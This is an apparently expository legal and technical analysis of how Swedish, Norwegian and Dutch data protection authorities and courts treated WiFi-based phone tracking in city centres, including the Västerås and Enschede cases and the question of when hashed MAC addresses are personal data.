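IMY still allowed the company to continue. Legitimate interests could serve as a legal basis under the Swedish act, as they later could under the GDPR, and IMY found that the company's interests outweighed the drivers' privacy. IMY gave weight to the immediate hashing and to the use of statistics about areas instead of individuals. The purchased list also left out owners who had protected identities or had opted out of marketing. IMY set no time limit, although Facility Labs had never deleted anything from its database. IMY required only that the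 company inform drivers, for example with signs.

IMY's reasoning about drivers' access to their own records is hard to follow. It accepted Facility Labs' claim that the company could not show drivers their records because it stored only codes. But IMY had also found that someone who knew the hash function could collect all the records for a given plate, so the company could presumably have hashed the plate of any driver who asked. IMY did not want to make the company handle readable plates again, since the coding was a decisive reason for allowing the system.

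### Twenty routers in Västerås

IMY was stricter about phone tracking. In December 2014, it began investigating a pilot project run by Västerås Citysamverkan, a city-centre development company owned equally by a city-centre association and a property owners' association. The municipality used the company's visitor statistics to plan the city and its safety measures. Bumbee Labs, a Stockholm firm, supplied the system.

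Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt personuppgiftslagen (1998:204) av Västerås Citysamverkan AB* (2015) describes about 20 WiFi routers in the innermost part of the city, 80 to 120 metres apart. The routers recorded the MAC address, signal strength and time for each device that had WiFi switched on. The system could use these data to calculate a device's position to within a few metres at best. Bumbee Labs estimated that 80 to 85% of the people in the area had a phone with WiFi on, partly because many cafés and shops offered free access.

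Bumbee Labs hashed each address with a salt on its own servers and stored the code with a position and a time. During the investigation, the two companies told IMY that they now changed the salt every week, deleted old salts and erased the codes after a week. They had chosen a week because Västerås Citysamverkan wanted to evaluate events and see how visitor flows varied from day to day. The system also shifted each recorded time at random by up to 20 minutes in either direction. Reports left out any result based on fewer than 30 devices, but the database still held those records, and a programmer could retrieve everything stored under a single code.

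The random shift gave only partial protection. Walking from one router to the next takes about a minute, so a shift of up to 20 minutes hides the order in which someone passed them. It does not hide habits as well. Suppose that a person arrives at the same time on five working days, and that the shifts are independent and evenly spread over the 40 minutes. One recorded time is typically wrong by

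40 ÷ √12 ≈ 11.5 minutes,

but the average of all five is typically wrong by only

11.5 ÷ √5 ≈ 5 minutes.

Someone with access to the database could therefore estimate when a phone's owner came to work and use the positions to see roughly where they worked.

### Why a week was too long

Västerås Citysamverkan believed that the system contained no personal data, so it had told the public nothing and had no written contract with Bumbee Labs about how the firm should handle the data. IMY rejected this view on 22 June 2015.

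IMY knew of no public register that linked MAC addresses to people. But a mobile operator or the owner of a WiFi network might have stored a customer's address with a name, and anyone who got hold of a phone could usually find out its address and its owner. The tracking operator could not know in advance which addresses somebody could trace, so it had to treat all of them as personal data. IMY added that a narrow reading of "personal data" would weaken a fundamental right, since most people carry a phone that nobody else uses. It knew of experiments with MAC randomisation but considered the practice too rare to affect its conclusion.

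The hashed addresses were personal data too, at least while the salt existed. Even without reversing a hash, someone might identify the device's owner by comparing the device's movements with where a person lived and worked. This reasoning is close to the Article 29 Working Party's tests of singling out and linkability, although IMY based it on the Swedish act and the 1995 directive.

IMY also had to decide whether the ePrivacy rule on access to users' devices applied, and it asked the Swedish telecoms regulator, PTS, for an opinion. PTS thought the rule applied only if whoever obtained the information did something to get it. Here, the phones sent out their addresses in search of nearby networks without any prompting from the routers. IMY followed this opinion. If the rule had applied, the operator would have needed consent from every phone user, and deleting the data faster would not have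 solved the problem.

The remaining option was to balance the interests, as in Täby. IMY accepted that Västerås Citysamverkan had a legitimate interest in visitor statistics and no interest in individuals. It also found the processing necessary, because other methods would have required great effort to achieve the same accuracy. But IMY decided that people's privacy weighed more, because the system could reveal a person's movements through the city for up to a week and people did not know about it. In Täby, drivers had not known about the collection either, but IMY had only ordered the company to tell them.

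IMY ordered Västerås Citysamverkan to either stop or submit a plan by 30 September 2015. To continue, it had to design the system so that nobody could map an individual's movements. IMY suggested erasing everything traceable to a phone as soon as the system had registered what it needed to count people at a given position. Brief storage was acceptable only if absolutely necessary for the technical processing.

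### What deletion within seconds changed

The company chose to change the system, and IMY found the changes sufficient on 30 October in a follow-up decision, also entitled *Tillsyn enligt personuppgiftslagen (1998:204) av Västerås Citysamverkan AB* (2015). The system now kept encrypted data about a phone for a few seconds while it calculated a position. It then irreversibly deleted the data and kept only statistics, such as the number of people passing a point and maps of the busiest areas.

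Suppose a phone on the main square sends a signal at noon. The system calculates its position, adds one to the count for the square and deletes the address within five seconds. Ten minutes later, the same phone sends a signal from the station. The system has no earlier record to compare it with, so it adds one to the station's count. The company can see how busy each place is, but not that the same person went from one to the other. It also cannot tell directly whether 1,000 detections over an afternoon came from 1,000 phones or from 500 phones detected twice each.

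The operator could therefore no longer measure routes or repeat visits, which JCDecaux had wanted to measure by keeping each code for four weeks. The operator could still use totals to compare a Saturday with a Tuesday, or a concert evening with an ordinary one. It had given these comparisons as its reason for keeping the codes for a week, which suggests that it had not needed the codes.

In Breakit's *Swedish Data Protection Authority gives criticised startup Bumbee Labs the green light*, the firm's founder, Staffan Liljestrand, compared the new version to the cables that count cars on major roads. The comparison fits the statistics but not how the system obtains them, because the routers still received the address of every phone, while a cable receives nothing that distinguishes one car from another.

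IMY did not treat the new system as anonymous from the start. In June it had found that processing began when the routers collected the addresses and sent them to Bumbee Labs' servers, before any hashing. In October it applied the same balance of interests as in its first decision but reached a different result, because the processing was now very short and people would be told about it.

IMY's approach let the operator count people but required it to put up signs and bind its supplier by contract. The operator would have had neither duty if the law did not cover the collection of addresses kept for only a few seconds. Even if that is too short for anyone to identify a passer-by, passers-by cannot see how long a router keeps their address, and a software change could extend the five seconds to a week again.

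The remaining conditions were modest. Västerås Citysamverkan had signed a contract that let Bumbee Labs use the data only on its instructions. It had also promised to put up signs in the city centre and post information on its website. IMY had not seen these in place and said it assumed they would meet the legal requirements. In June it had asked for the public information to include the operator's identity, the purpose, the types of data and whatever else people needed to exercise their rights.

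The second decision has some gaps. IMY relied on what the companies told it in a letter and at a meeting, and did not report a new inspection of the system. It also did not reconsider necessity. In June it had accepted that other methods could hardly measure visitor flows as accurately, but by October the system only produced counts and maps, which other sensors might also provide. The opt-out that the company had planned in the spring no longer appeared in the decision. Keeping it would have been awkward, because the system would have had to store objectors' addresses for far longer than anyone else's.

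### Norway's project on three technologies

In 2016, Norway's Datatilsynet wrote a report on WiFi and Bluetooth tracking, beacons and "intelligent" video analytics, *Sporing i det offentlige rom* ("Tracking in public spaces"). According to its *Årsrapport for 2016*, the authority explained how the technologies worked, how widely Norwegian businesses used them and how they affected privacy. It also gave businesses guidelines for using them within the Norwegian Personal Data Act. In spring 2016, it hosted a meeting of the Berlin Group, whose papers on location tracking and video analytics had appeared in January.

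The authority presented its views on beacons and cameras on 2 December 2016, in the slides *Tracking online and offline* (Datatilsynet, 2016). The project also covered passive sensors, but the slides contain no separate assessment of them.

Datatilsynet's first requirement for beacons was "consent, consent, consent". The app had to request it, explain clearly what it was for, keep it separate from other terms and let the user withdraw it. A customer who accepted the general terms of a loyalty app would therefore not have agreed to tracking in the shop. The app also had to state who was tracking the user and why. Datatilsynet was less sure about signs on the premises, which it listed with a question mark.

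After the user had agreed, the business had to collect only the data its purpose required, use them for nothing else, delete them, and know where they went. Knowing where the data go matters because an app often contains software from other companies, which may also receive the user's location. Datatilsynet also recommended that beacons change their identifiers. If a beacon's identifier stays the same, any company that has recorded the beacon's position can use the identifier to locate people through its own app. Businesses had to take special care in sensitive places and could not use beacons in a discriminatory or offensive way.

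Datatilsynet treated video analytics as camera surveillance. The operator did not need consent, but it needed a compelling purpose and interests that outweighed those of the people filmed. A commercial purpose was not enough, which seems to rule out using cameras to sort customers by age or sex for advertising. Sweden had been more lenient in Täby, where the Stockholm county board found that the plate reader was not a surveillance camera because it could not produce a picture that people could view. IMY could therefore accept advertising as a legitimate interest under general data protection law.

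Operators in Norway had to delete recordings after seven days, or 30 in some cases, and Datatilsynet applied the same limits to metadata, meaning the descriptions that the software produces. According to the slides, such descriptions make footage searchable, so nobody needs to watch it. Without the limits on metadata, a shopping centre could have erased its video after a week and kept a log of when each person in a red jacket had entered and where they had gone. Datatilsynet put a question mark after "statistics", leaving open whether operators had to delete those too. If a system recognised faces or number plates, operators had to say so on signs.

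### Inspections before the new law

Datatilsynet followed the report with inspections, as it had done after earlier reports on big data and online advertising. It hoped that a few cases would influence a whole industry and make people more aware of how shopping centres, for example, tracked them. By December 2016, it had carried out one inspection each of WiFi tracking, beacons and video analytics. The 2016 annual report describes all three as visits in its text, but a table in the same report lists one visit and two inspections by letter. The authority's account of the project names no companies and gives no findings. Datatilsynet expected to close the cases in 2017 and planned to carry out new inspections and look at other technologies that year.

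Datatilsynet then spent much of its time preparing for the GDPR. Its *Årsrapport for 2017* shows that inspections fell from 85 to 24, and only one of the 24 concerned tracking in public spaces. The public didn't raise the issue much either. The authority's advice service answered 10,424 enquiries that year, and 11% were about tracking and monitoring, but these mainly concerned the workplace. Employees often know that their employer reads their email or follows their van by GPS, whereas shoppers rarely notice a WiFi sensor and so have little reason to complain.

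In its slides, Datatilsynet also asks how an authority should inspect an algorithm. An inspector can fairly easily look at a sign or check the date of the oldest recording, but it is harder to establish what the software infers about people and whether it treats some groups worse than others.

### Consent on a screen, a balance in the street

The Norwegian demand for consent is consistent with the Swedish decision to do without it, because users can give consent through an app but passers-by have no way to give it to a router on a lamp post. IMY noted that Västerås Citysamverkan had no consent, no contract with passers-by and no legal obligation to count them, which left only the balance of interests as a legal basis.

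When people have not consented to tracking, nearly all their protection has to come from the system's design. A beacon app may keep a user's visits for some time if the user has agreed, but the Västerås routers could keep an address only for the calculation. AP's 2016 order to Bluetrace set similarly strict limits for passers-by and allowed longer storage only for shop visitors. IMY had no reason to make that distinction in an open city centre.

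The Västerås decisions still have commercial value. Breakit reported that some of Bumbee Labs' customers had waited for IMY's answer before using the service. In *GDPR-compliant vs approved by an authority*, the firm still advertises its WiFi method as the only one in Europe that a data protection authority has approved. But IMY found only that one customer in one city had done enough to correct the faults IMY had identified, under an act that the GDPR replaced in May 2018.

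Much of the reasoning still applies under the GDPR, which also covers data that exist only briefly. But the operator in Västerås was a private company and could rely on legitimate interests. A municipality that counts pedestrians as part of its official tasks needs another legal basis, even if it deletes every address within seconds.

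## The Enschede case and the limits of anonymisation, 2017 to 2026

The Dutch city of Enschede counted phones in its centre for much the same purpose as Västerås, but its supplier kept each phone's code for more than six months. In March 2021, AP fined the city 600,000 euros for processing personal data without a legal basis. A district court annulled the fine in 2024 because AP had not proved that anyone was reasonably likely to identify the phones' owners. The Dutch Council of State left the annulment in place in July 2026, but neither court ruled that the codes were anonymous.

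### From eleven sensors to a visitor count

On 5 September 2017, the mayor and aldermen of Enschede decided to replace the annual manual count of pedestrians with sensors that ran day and night. The city had invested heavily in its centre and wanted to measure the effects. *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2021), the decision by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) to fine the city, describes the system in detail. The contract went to City Traffic, and the research firm Bureau RMC took over in May 2018. RMC hired another company to run the sensors and process the data. AP blacked out this company's name, but Gemeente Enschede's *Bezwaarschrift boetebesluit Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wifitellingen* (2021), a letter to the city council, identifies it as PFM.

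The sensors were ordinary consumer routers in eleven shops, each with a range of 20 to 30 metres, about as far as the other side of the street. When a phone with WiFi switched on came into range, the sensor kept its MAC address in working memory until two minutes after the phone had left. The sensor sent the server one message when the phone arrived and another after it left. Each message contained the hashed address, the signal strength, the sensor's number and the time to the second. All the sensors used the same hashing method, which did not change from May 2018, so a phone had the same hashed address in every street and every month.

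Each night, software merged the two messages into one record with a dwell time and added it to a long-term table covering six to seven months. The software left out phones with randomised addresses. RMC then removed repeat detections to estimate the number of unique visitors. Its director told AP that clients were interested in wallets, and that someone detected ten times was still only one buyer. RMC also adjusted the totals to account for cyclists and people without WiFi, using a manual count from when it installed the sensors. The city received only estimates, such as weekly visitor numbers and hourly numbers for each sensor.

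Before adding a day's records to the table, the software also applied two filters. One removed phones whose owners had entered their MAC address on an opt-out page, although the sensors continued to pick them up. The other, meant to remove residents, deleted a phone's records for the day if the phone had entered or left the range of the same sensor both between 5 and 7 a.m. and between 10 p.m. and midnight. A resident who stayed at home all day, or who left early and returned for dinner, remained in the data. The software ran this test afresh each night, although the city's website told residents that once the filter had recognised their phone, it would ignore it every day.

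AP published its views on WiFi tracking on 30 November 2018, and the city had RMC switch off the sensors from 10 December to 3 January. From 1 January 2019, at the city's request, the server cut the last three characters from every code, including the codes already in the table. RMC considered the data anonymous from then on. The city had the sensors switched off permanently from 1 May 2020, while AP's case was still under way.

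AP estimated that the system had processed data from about 1.8 million devices since the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018. It could not count them, because RMC had deleted the older records. The table for 1 June to 6 December 2019 contained 671,701 different codes, and about 16,000 of them were new in the last week. AP assumed that the first 27 weeks after May 2018 had looked the same, and that 16,000 new devices had appeared in each of the 70 weeks after that:

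671,701 + 70 × 16,000 = 1,791,701.

This figure is rough because it includes the weeks when the sensors were off and counts each device separately, even if one person carries several.

### Four patterns in the shortened codes

AP's investigation began with a complaint on 17 July 2018 from someone who had already complained to the city, and two similar complaints followed. On 29 May 2019, inspectors visited some of the shops and questioned RMC's director and two PFM employees in Amsterdam. RMC's director had said that the sensors hashed each address immediately, but AP analysed their source code and found that they first stored the address in readable form.

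AP then tested whether shortening the codes had made the data anonymous. If enough phones in the centre shared a code, their visits would overlap and hide any one person's routine. An inspector plotted the records of several codes that appeared often over twelve weeks in the summer of 2019, and AP published four of the plots.

The first code appeared near one sensor in the Langestraat on Monday afternoons, on Wednesdays and Saturdays from about 10 to 6, and on Thursdays from 10 to 9. It also appeared for a few hours on the last Sunday of each month. These times largely matched the local opening hours, including Thursday's late opening, so AP thought the phone might belong to someone who worked in a shop there. The second code was detected many times at night and probably belonged to a resident whom the filter had removed on only some days. The third passed many of the sensors between 8 and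 11 in the morning from Tuesday to Friday, as a parcel courier might. The fourth moved through the centre between 4 and 5 in the morning from Tuesday to Saturday.

Each of these regular patterns very probably came from a single phone, which is good evidence that someone with the table could follow individual phones for months. The evidence that someone could identify the owners is weaker, because AP only guessed at who they were. It did not report that anyone had gone to the Langestraat to compare the first pattern with a staff rota, or had waited for the person who walked at 4 in the morning.

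### Three ways to identify a passer-by

AP accepted that the data did not relate to an "identified" person, because neither a MAC address nor a hashed one directly reveals who somebody is. It therefore had to show that people were identifiable, and described three ways a PFM employee could have found out who they were.

The first method used the sensor itself. An employee with access to its memory could see a new phone appear and, at the same moment, look down the street or at a camera image to see who was walking into range. On a quiet street, that might be only one person. The employee could then check the match by asking the person for their MAC address. AP had used the same reasoning against Bluetrace in 2015.

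The second used the current day's table. If a phone had arrived but not yet left, its owner was still near the sensor, probably at home or at work. An employee could go there and see who it was. The third used the long-term table to predict where someone would be. The 4 a.m. walker was an example, since hardly anyone else was on the street at that hour.

These methods matter because the code stayed the same. An employee who matched a face to a code on one quiet morning could look up everywhere that phone had been for the previous six months. AP made a similar argument in its reply to the city, saying that the identifier had changed too little over time, so it didn't matter whether anyone could recover the original MAC address.

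AP considered that none of the three methods required excessive time, money or staff, and that it was irrelevant that PFM's employees did not use them. It found that RMC could do the same, because its contract gave it access to all of PFM's data. The city could too, through its contract with RMC.

The opt-out page suggests another method, which was not among AP's three. Owners who objected to tracking entered their phone's MAC address. To remove the phone, the software had to convert that address to a shortened code and search for the code in the data. Anyone who could run the software and knew a person's MAC address could presumably have found that person's visits in the same way, without waiting in the street. An employer or a café with its own WiFi might have had the address.

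For the period after January 2019, AP also applied the three tests for anonymous data from the Article 29 Working Party's 2014 opinion. The shortened codes failed the linkability test because the system used them to link records, first to join arrivals with departures and then to remove repeat detections. A PFM employee had said that, even with the shortened codes, the firm could tell with some certainty that the same phone had been at sensor A and later at sensor B. AP found that the four patterns also made it possible to single people out and to infer where they slept or worked. AP concluded that failing one test was enough to rule out anonymity, although the opinion calls for a thorough evaluation of the identification risks when a test is failed.

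### How short a code would have to be

Shortening a code hides a phone only if other phones end up with the same code. The public version of AP's decision gives the number of characters that the server removed but not the length of the codes, so this calculation is only illustrative. Suppose that 40 bits remained after the cut. There would be 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible codes for 1.8 million phones. If the phones are spread evenly over the codes, the chance that a particular phone shares its code with another is about

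1,800,000 ÷ 2^40 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 1 in 610,000. Only about three of the 1.8 million phones would share a code. If the codes had the same format as a MAC address, with 12 characters of 4 bits each, 36 bits would remain and about 47 phones would share a code. JCDecaux's plan to cut a half-byte from each address had the same weakness.

For about ten phones to share each code, there could be only

1,800,000 ÷ 10 = 180,000 codes,

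which is about 17.5 bits. With 12-character codes, the server would have had to remove eight characters instead of three.

The table covered only about half a year at a time, so 180,000 codes for its 671,701 phones would mean fewer than four phones per code. Even ten may be too few, because sharing a code does not protect every phone equally. If a shop assistant shares a code with nine day trippers, the table shows nine scattered visits and the assistant's shifts, week after week, so the routine stands out almost as clearly as before.

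Shorter codes would also have affected the counts, though perhaps not those the city needed most. If 1,000 phones pass in an hour and there are 180,000 possible codes, only about three pairs of phones share a code. An hourly count would therefore remain almost exact, but someone could also still follow most phones for that hour. Over six months, RMC could no longer have counted unique visitors directly. Changing the codes every day and deleting the old salts would have been a simpler way to prevent recognition over longer periods.

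### What the city replied

The city mainly replied that it received only anonymous totals, but it also disputed each step of AP's argument. It said that the readable addresses stayed on the sensor for a few milliseconds and that nobody could access them there. AP cited the source code, in which one module kept each address while the phone was in range and for two minutes afterwards. The city called the location too vague, because a sensor could in theory reach 70 metres and its number did not show where it was. AP replied that the installers had adjusted each sensor to the width of its street, and that PFM knew where all the sensors were.

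The city also argued that a person's past routine could not realistically be used to identify them, and that about 70% of the counts were of one-off visits, which form no pattern. AP accepted the percentage but replied that the system had still recorded tens of thousands of people more than once. It added that one-off visitors were identifiable at the sensor. This second point is weaker, because an employee would have had to be watching during the person's only visit.

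The city pointed out that two phones could have the same shortened code, and that card terminals, televisions and printers also send signals. The calculation above suggests that shared codes were very rare, at least if the codes were close to the length of a MAC address. AP replied that printers do not move between sensors.

The city's most persuasive objections were practical. At busy times, hundreds or even thousands of people could be near the sensors, and the data reached the server with a delay. The city also thought it unrealistic that an employee would stop strangers in the street to ask for their MAC address, and said that the firms had no list to compare it with. The AP replied that asking was only one way of checking and that some people, such as the night walker, would be very easy to identify, but it offered no test in which someone had actually been identified.

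The city also denied being the controller, arguing that RMC had designed the method, decided how to hash and store the data, and could sell information to others. AP held that the city had decided why to measure, how many sensors to use and where to put them. The contract named the city as the controller, and RMC had stopped the measurements twice on the city's instructions. Under EU Court of Justice case law, a controller does not need access to the data.

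### No legal basis for a municipality

Because AP considered the data personal, the city needed one of the six legal bases in the GDPR. Three of them did not apply, because the city had not asked passers-by for consent, did not need the counts for a contract with them, and was not protecting anyone's life or safety by counting.

AP found no law that required the city to count visitors, so the city could not rely on a legal obligation. The city relied mainly on its public task. It cited the Dutch Municipalities Act, which gives the mayor and aldermen the daily administration of the municipality, and argued that the legislature had deliberately kept this wording broad. AP agreed that the measurements served a task in the public interest but found the provision too general, because a citizen could not tell from it that the city might record phones in the street, which data it would collect or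 how long it would keep the data. The other provisions the city cited gave powers to other municipal bodies, and its policy papers were not law. AP added that a municipality could have a legal basis for counting visitors if a more specific rule provided one.

In AP's view, the city would also have failed the necessity test. The city told AP that it needed to know only how many people were at a given place and time, not how they moved through the centre. An infrared counter can provide that number without recording any identifiers. The city objected that such counters count the same person twice, and that manual counts are expensive and more intrusive because the person counting sees everyone. AP thought statistical corrections could deal with double counting. RMC already used similar corrections for cyclists, so the city could hardly object to them in principle.

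The city had originally relied on legitimate interests, telling the complainant in December 2017 that its interest was the responsible use of public money. But the GDPR does not allow public authorities to rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks. AP made an exception only for typical business activities, such as securing a town hall. The city pointed out that AP had accepted visitor counts as a legitimate interest in the Bluetrace case, but Bluetrace was a company. If the shopkeepers had ordered the same sensors, they might therefore have been able to rely on legitimate interests, although they would still have had to pass the balancing test.

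The city also argued that RMC had followed AP's instructions in 2016 and had heard nothing further, so it could assume that AP approved of its method. AP replied that it had closed that earlier inquiry with a letter in which it expressly gave no opinion on the method.

### The fine and the objection

AP's rules set a range of 300,000 to 750,000 euros for this type of violation, with a starting point of 525,000. AP added 75,000 because the processing had lasted almost two years, had affected hundreds of thousands of people, and involved data that could reveal sensitive matters such as visits to medical institutions. It gave the city no reduction for its clean record or its cooperation, and found that the city should have examined what RMC collected instead of trusting a commercial supplier. AP did not expect the fine to cause the city financial difficulty, because the city had general reserves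 of almost 60 million euros.

The fine became public on 29 April 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Enschede council fined for snooping on citizens via their phones* (2021) reported that the city had tracked residents' phones to measure crowding in parts of the centre. An AP spokesperson told the trade publication Computable that other municipalities seemed to be using WiFi tracking too and should examine their systems critically.

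In July 2021, the city told its council about ten grounds of objection. It maintained that it had never followed anyone and that the counts involved no personal data. It also objected that AP had relied on statements and source code without testing how the sensors worked, and had not formally heard PFM on its findings. The city said more than 200 other municipalities had commissioned similar counts and none had received a fine. It thought an order to stop, backed by a penalty payment, would have been more fitting. AP had started with such an order against Bluetrace. AP rejected the objection, and the city went to court.

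### The courts leave the fine annulled

On 2 February 2024, the District Court of Overijssel annulled the fine. According to *Data Privacy nieuwsbrief februari 2024* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm BarentsKrans, the court found that AP had not sufficiently investigated or proved that identification was plausible. An authority that imposes a fine has to prove the violation, and this violation depended on the data being personal. AP had described how an employee might identify someone, but had not shown that this was reasonably likely to happen.

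AP appealed to the Council of State, the highest court for most Dutch administrative cases, but no longer defended its three methods. It argued instead that the system identified people directly. To count unique visitors, the city had to distinguish each phone from the others by its MAC address and location, and AP contended that this alone amounted to identification. AP had made the same argument to the district court, which had not examined it.

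The Council of State did not examine this argument either. Rechtspraak's *Jurisprudentienieuwsbrief Bestuursrecht* (2026), the Dutch judiciary's official digest, summarises the ruling of 29 July 2026, ECLI:NL:RVS:2026:4403. The court saw no reason why AP could not have put forward and proved the argument when it decided on the fine. In principle, an authority may not wait until the case is in court to explain exactly why there was a punishable violation. AP had not otherwise contested the substance of the district court's judgment, so the annulment stood.

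AP would have struggled to make the argument earlier without contradicting itself, because its 2021 decision stated that the data did not relate to an identified person, and all three methods followed from that. The rule against late arguments also spared the city from having to answer a new claim after it had spent years answering the claim that an employee could find the night walker.

Some press reports claim more than these rulings established. Gemeente.nu's *Raad van State* (2026) states that the codes and location data cannot be traced to people and that the Council of State agreed with the district court, but the official summary shows that the Council of State made no finding about traceability. The report also dates the fine first to 2022 and later, correctly, to March 2021. After the 2024 judgment, Computable wrote that WiFi tracking of crowds did not harm privacy at all, and PFM's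 chief executive, Bart Schmitz, took it as established that the sensors met strict privacy standards. However, the court had found too little evidence of a violation and had not certified the sensors. A one-line summary of *Annotatie* (2024), a legal commentary on the first judgment, more carefully states that AP had imposed the fine on incorrect grounds.

In April 2026, after reports that the telecom provider Odido had passed on MAC addresses from customers' routers, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that a MAC address can be personal data. Dave Borghuis, who had first raised the Enschede matter, regretted its outcome, according to Drimble's *Geen `wifiboete`, klokkenluider reageert* (2026).

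### Is telling phones apart the same as identifying people?

The EU Court of Justice had already partly answered the question that the Council of State left open, in its 2016 Breyer judgment. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. The addresses changed with each new connection, and only a visitor's internet provider knew who had used which one. The Court held that such an address does not relate to an *identified* person, because it does not directly reveal who owns or uses the computer. It could still relate to an *identifiable* person, since the website operator appeared to have legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's data, for example after a cyberattack.

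The first part of the judgment makes AP's late argument difficult. A MAC address, or a code made from one, distinguishes a phone much as an IP address distinguishes a connection, and neither contains a name. Zwenne (2024), a Leiden law professor and practising lawyer, draws this conclusion in *Actualiteiten AVG & UAVG*. He argues that singling someone out is not yet identifying them, because identification, though it does not require a name, requires more than the ability to tell one record from another. In *Het begrip «persoonsgegevens» en het belang van Enschede*, a lecture on the case, Zwenne (2024) also separates counting passers-by from tracking them.

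There is a good argument for AP's reading. The GDPR's recital on identifiability mentions singling out as one of the means of identifying a person, and its definition of personal data lists location data and online identifiers. The French court in the JCDecaux case also refused to call data anonymous if they allow singling out. Privacy can suffer even without a name, because a shop that recognises a returning phone can treat its owner differently from other customers. The Enschede case is a poor test of this argument because the reports contained only totals. But the recital's description of singling out as a *means* of identification fits Zwenne's reading at least as well as AP's.

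Breyer offered better support for AP's original argument, though AP may have read too much into it. The Court said that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if the time, cost and labour involved make it practically impossible. AP found that its three methods were neither prohibited nor practically impossible, so it considered the test met. However, a method can be lawful and feasible without anyone being reasonably likely to use it. The website operator in Breyer had an understandable reason to want a name after an attack, but AP did not explain why a PFM employee would wait for someone at 4 in the morning.

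A criminal investigation could have provided such a reason. Bluetrace had given its measurements to investigators, and if someone had broken into a shop in the Langestraat at 4.30, the police might have asked PFM which phones had been nearby. They could have combined the answer with camera footage or a suspect's phone. AP had included cameras in its methods and briefly mentioned that the city's other "smart city" data could be linked to the sensors, but it did not work out a concrete case like this one. Evidence of such a request would have made the Enschede case more like Breyer.

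### Personal data for whom?

In EDPS v SRB, the EU Court considered whether data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key that linked the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their data.

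The EU's General Court first ruled for the SRB. *Gegevensbescherming* (2024) explains that the court objected because the supervisor had not examined whether Deloitte had lawful and practicable means of obtaining the additional information it needed to identify the authors. The Overijssel court criticised AP on similar grounds. In both cases, an authority had concluded that people were identifiable without investigating closely enough who could identify them and how.

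On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment but accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people concerned. The data remained personal for the SRB, which had the key. The SRB's duty to inform the people who had commented arose when it collected their comments, so that duty had to be judged from the SRB's position, regardless of what Deloitte could later do with the codes.

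Under the judgment, if Enschede received a table showing 4,200 visitors on a Saturday and could not trace that number to individuals, the table was not personal data in the city's hands. The judgment gives less guidance on the sensors. PFM collected the readable addresses, ran the hashing software and knew where every sensor was, so its position was closer to the SRB's than to Deloitte's. Unlike the SRB, which could look up each author in its key, PFM had no list connecting phones with names. Whether the sensors handled personal data therefore still depends on how realistic it was to find a phone's owner by other means.

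The city also cannot settle the matter by pointing out that it only saw totals. If PFM's data were personal, the city would still have to answer for them as controller. Otherwise, any organisation could avoid the GDPR by ordering a count from a supplier and asking only for the results.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, from January 2025, were stricter than the Court's judgment eight months later. Under the draft, coded data remain personal if someone could use additional information to attribute them to a person, even if different parties hold the data and the additional information. After the judgment, this can no longer hold for every recipient. The draft's warning that other details in a record may together reveal a person, even if the code does not, still applies to Enschede. There, those details were the sensor's number and the time to the second. Rounding the times to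 the hour would have made the first two of AP's methods much harder, whereas cutting three characters from the code did nothing to prevent them. In December 2025, the EDPB met interested parties to discuss what the judgment meant for its guidance on pseudonymisation and anonymisation.

### The proposal to narrow the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a relative concept of personal data into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The Commission would also gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data cease to be personal for certain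 organisations.

The Commission presents the change as a clarification that follows from the Court's judgments, but the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor said in a joint opinion in February 2026 that the text went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They urged the European Parliament and the Council, which have to agree on any change, not to adopt it.

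The present definition of personal data also takes into account the means that "another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. The proposed wording drops the reference to another person, which could matter a great deal for a company like PFM. Suppose a sensor firm has only codes and times, while the shop next door has camera footage with the same times. Under the present definition, an authority can ask whether the shop or the police are reasonably likely to combine the two. Under the proposed wording, the authority would focus on what the sensor firm itself is likely to do, and the firm could say that it has no interest in the footage. If the firm sold the codes to the shop, they could become personal data for the shop even if they had not been personal data for the firm.

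The proposal would not settle AP's late argument, because it does not define what it means to identify someone. If recognising the same phone again is enough, the system identified people whenever it filtered out repeat detections to count unique visitors. Otherwise, an authority has to show a realistic way to trace the phone to its owner, and AP had not convinced the Overijssel court that it had shown one.

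## Consent and the other legal bases for phone tracking, 2017 to 2026

An operator whose sensors process personal data needs a legal basis. Passive sensors collect data from passers-by who usually haven't consented, so companies have relied on legitimate interests and cities on a public task. In 2017, the European Commission proposed a rule that would have let operators collect phone signals after putting up a notice. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so operators still have to justify phone tracking under the GDPR. They can draw on national guidance, such as the guide that four Spanish authorities published in May 2024.

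### Why a sign is not consent

Consent under the GDPR requires a clear action by someone who has received the necessary information and has a real chance to refuse. A sign at the entrance to a shopping street can at best provide the information, because reading it and walking on is not a clear act of agreement. In *Opinion 6/2017* (2017), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) pointed out that people in a busy area may not notice a sign. If the sensors cover a whole district, the signs may stand only at its outer edges, and someone who comes up from a metro station in the middle would not pass one.

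Leaving a phone's WiFi on does not count as consent either, because people leave it on to use the internet. Often the only way to refuse tracking was to switch off basic functions of the phone, and the EDPS did not think anyone should have to do that.

A passive sensor also gives the operator no way to ask for consent. AEPD considers it materially impossible to request consent from someone whose phone has not joined the network, and advises operators to rule out consent in principle as a legal basis. Timing is another problem, because the sensor receives a phone's address before the operator can check whether its owner agreed.

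### Where people can agree

An operator can obtain consent if it can reach people on a screen or at a desk. The Article 29 Working Party gave three examples in *Opinion 01/2017 on the Proposed Regulation for the ePrivacy Regulation (2002/58/EC)* (2017): an app that invites people to allow tracking in specified areas in exchange for offers, a check-in point inside the building, and a consent page in a WiFi hotspot.

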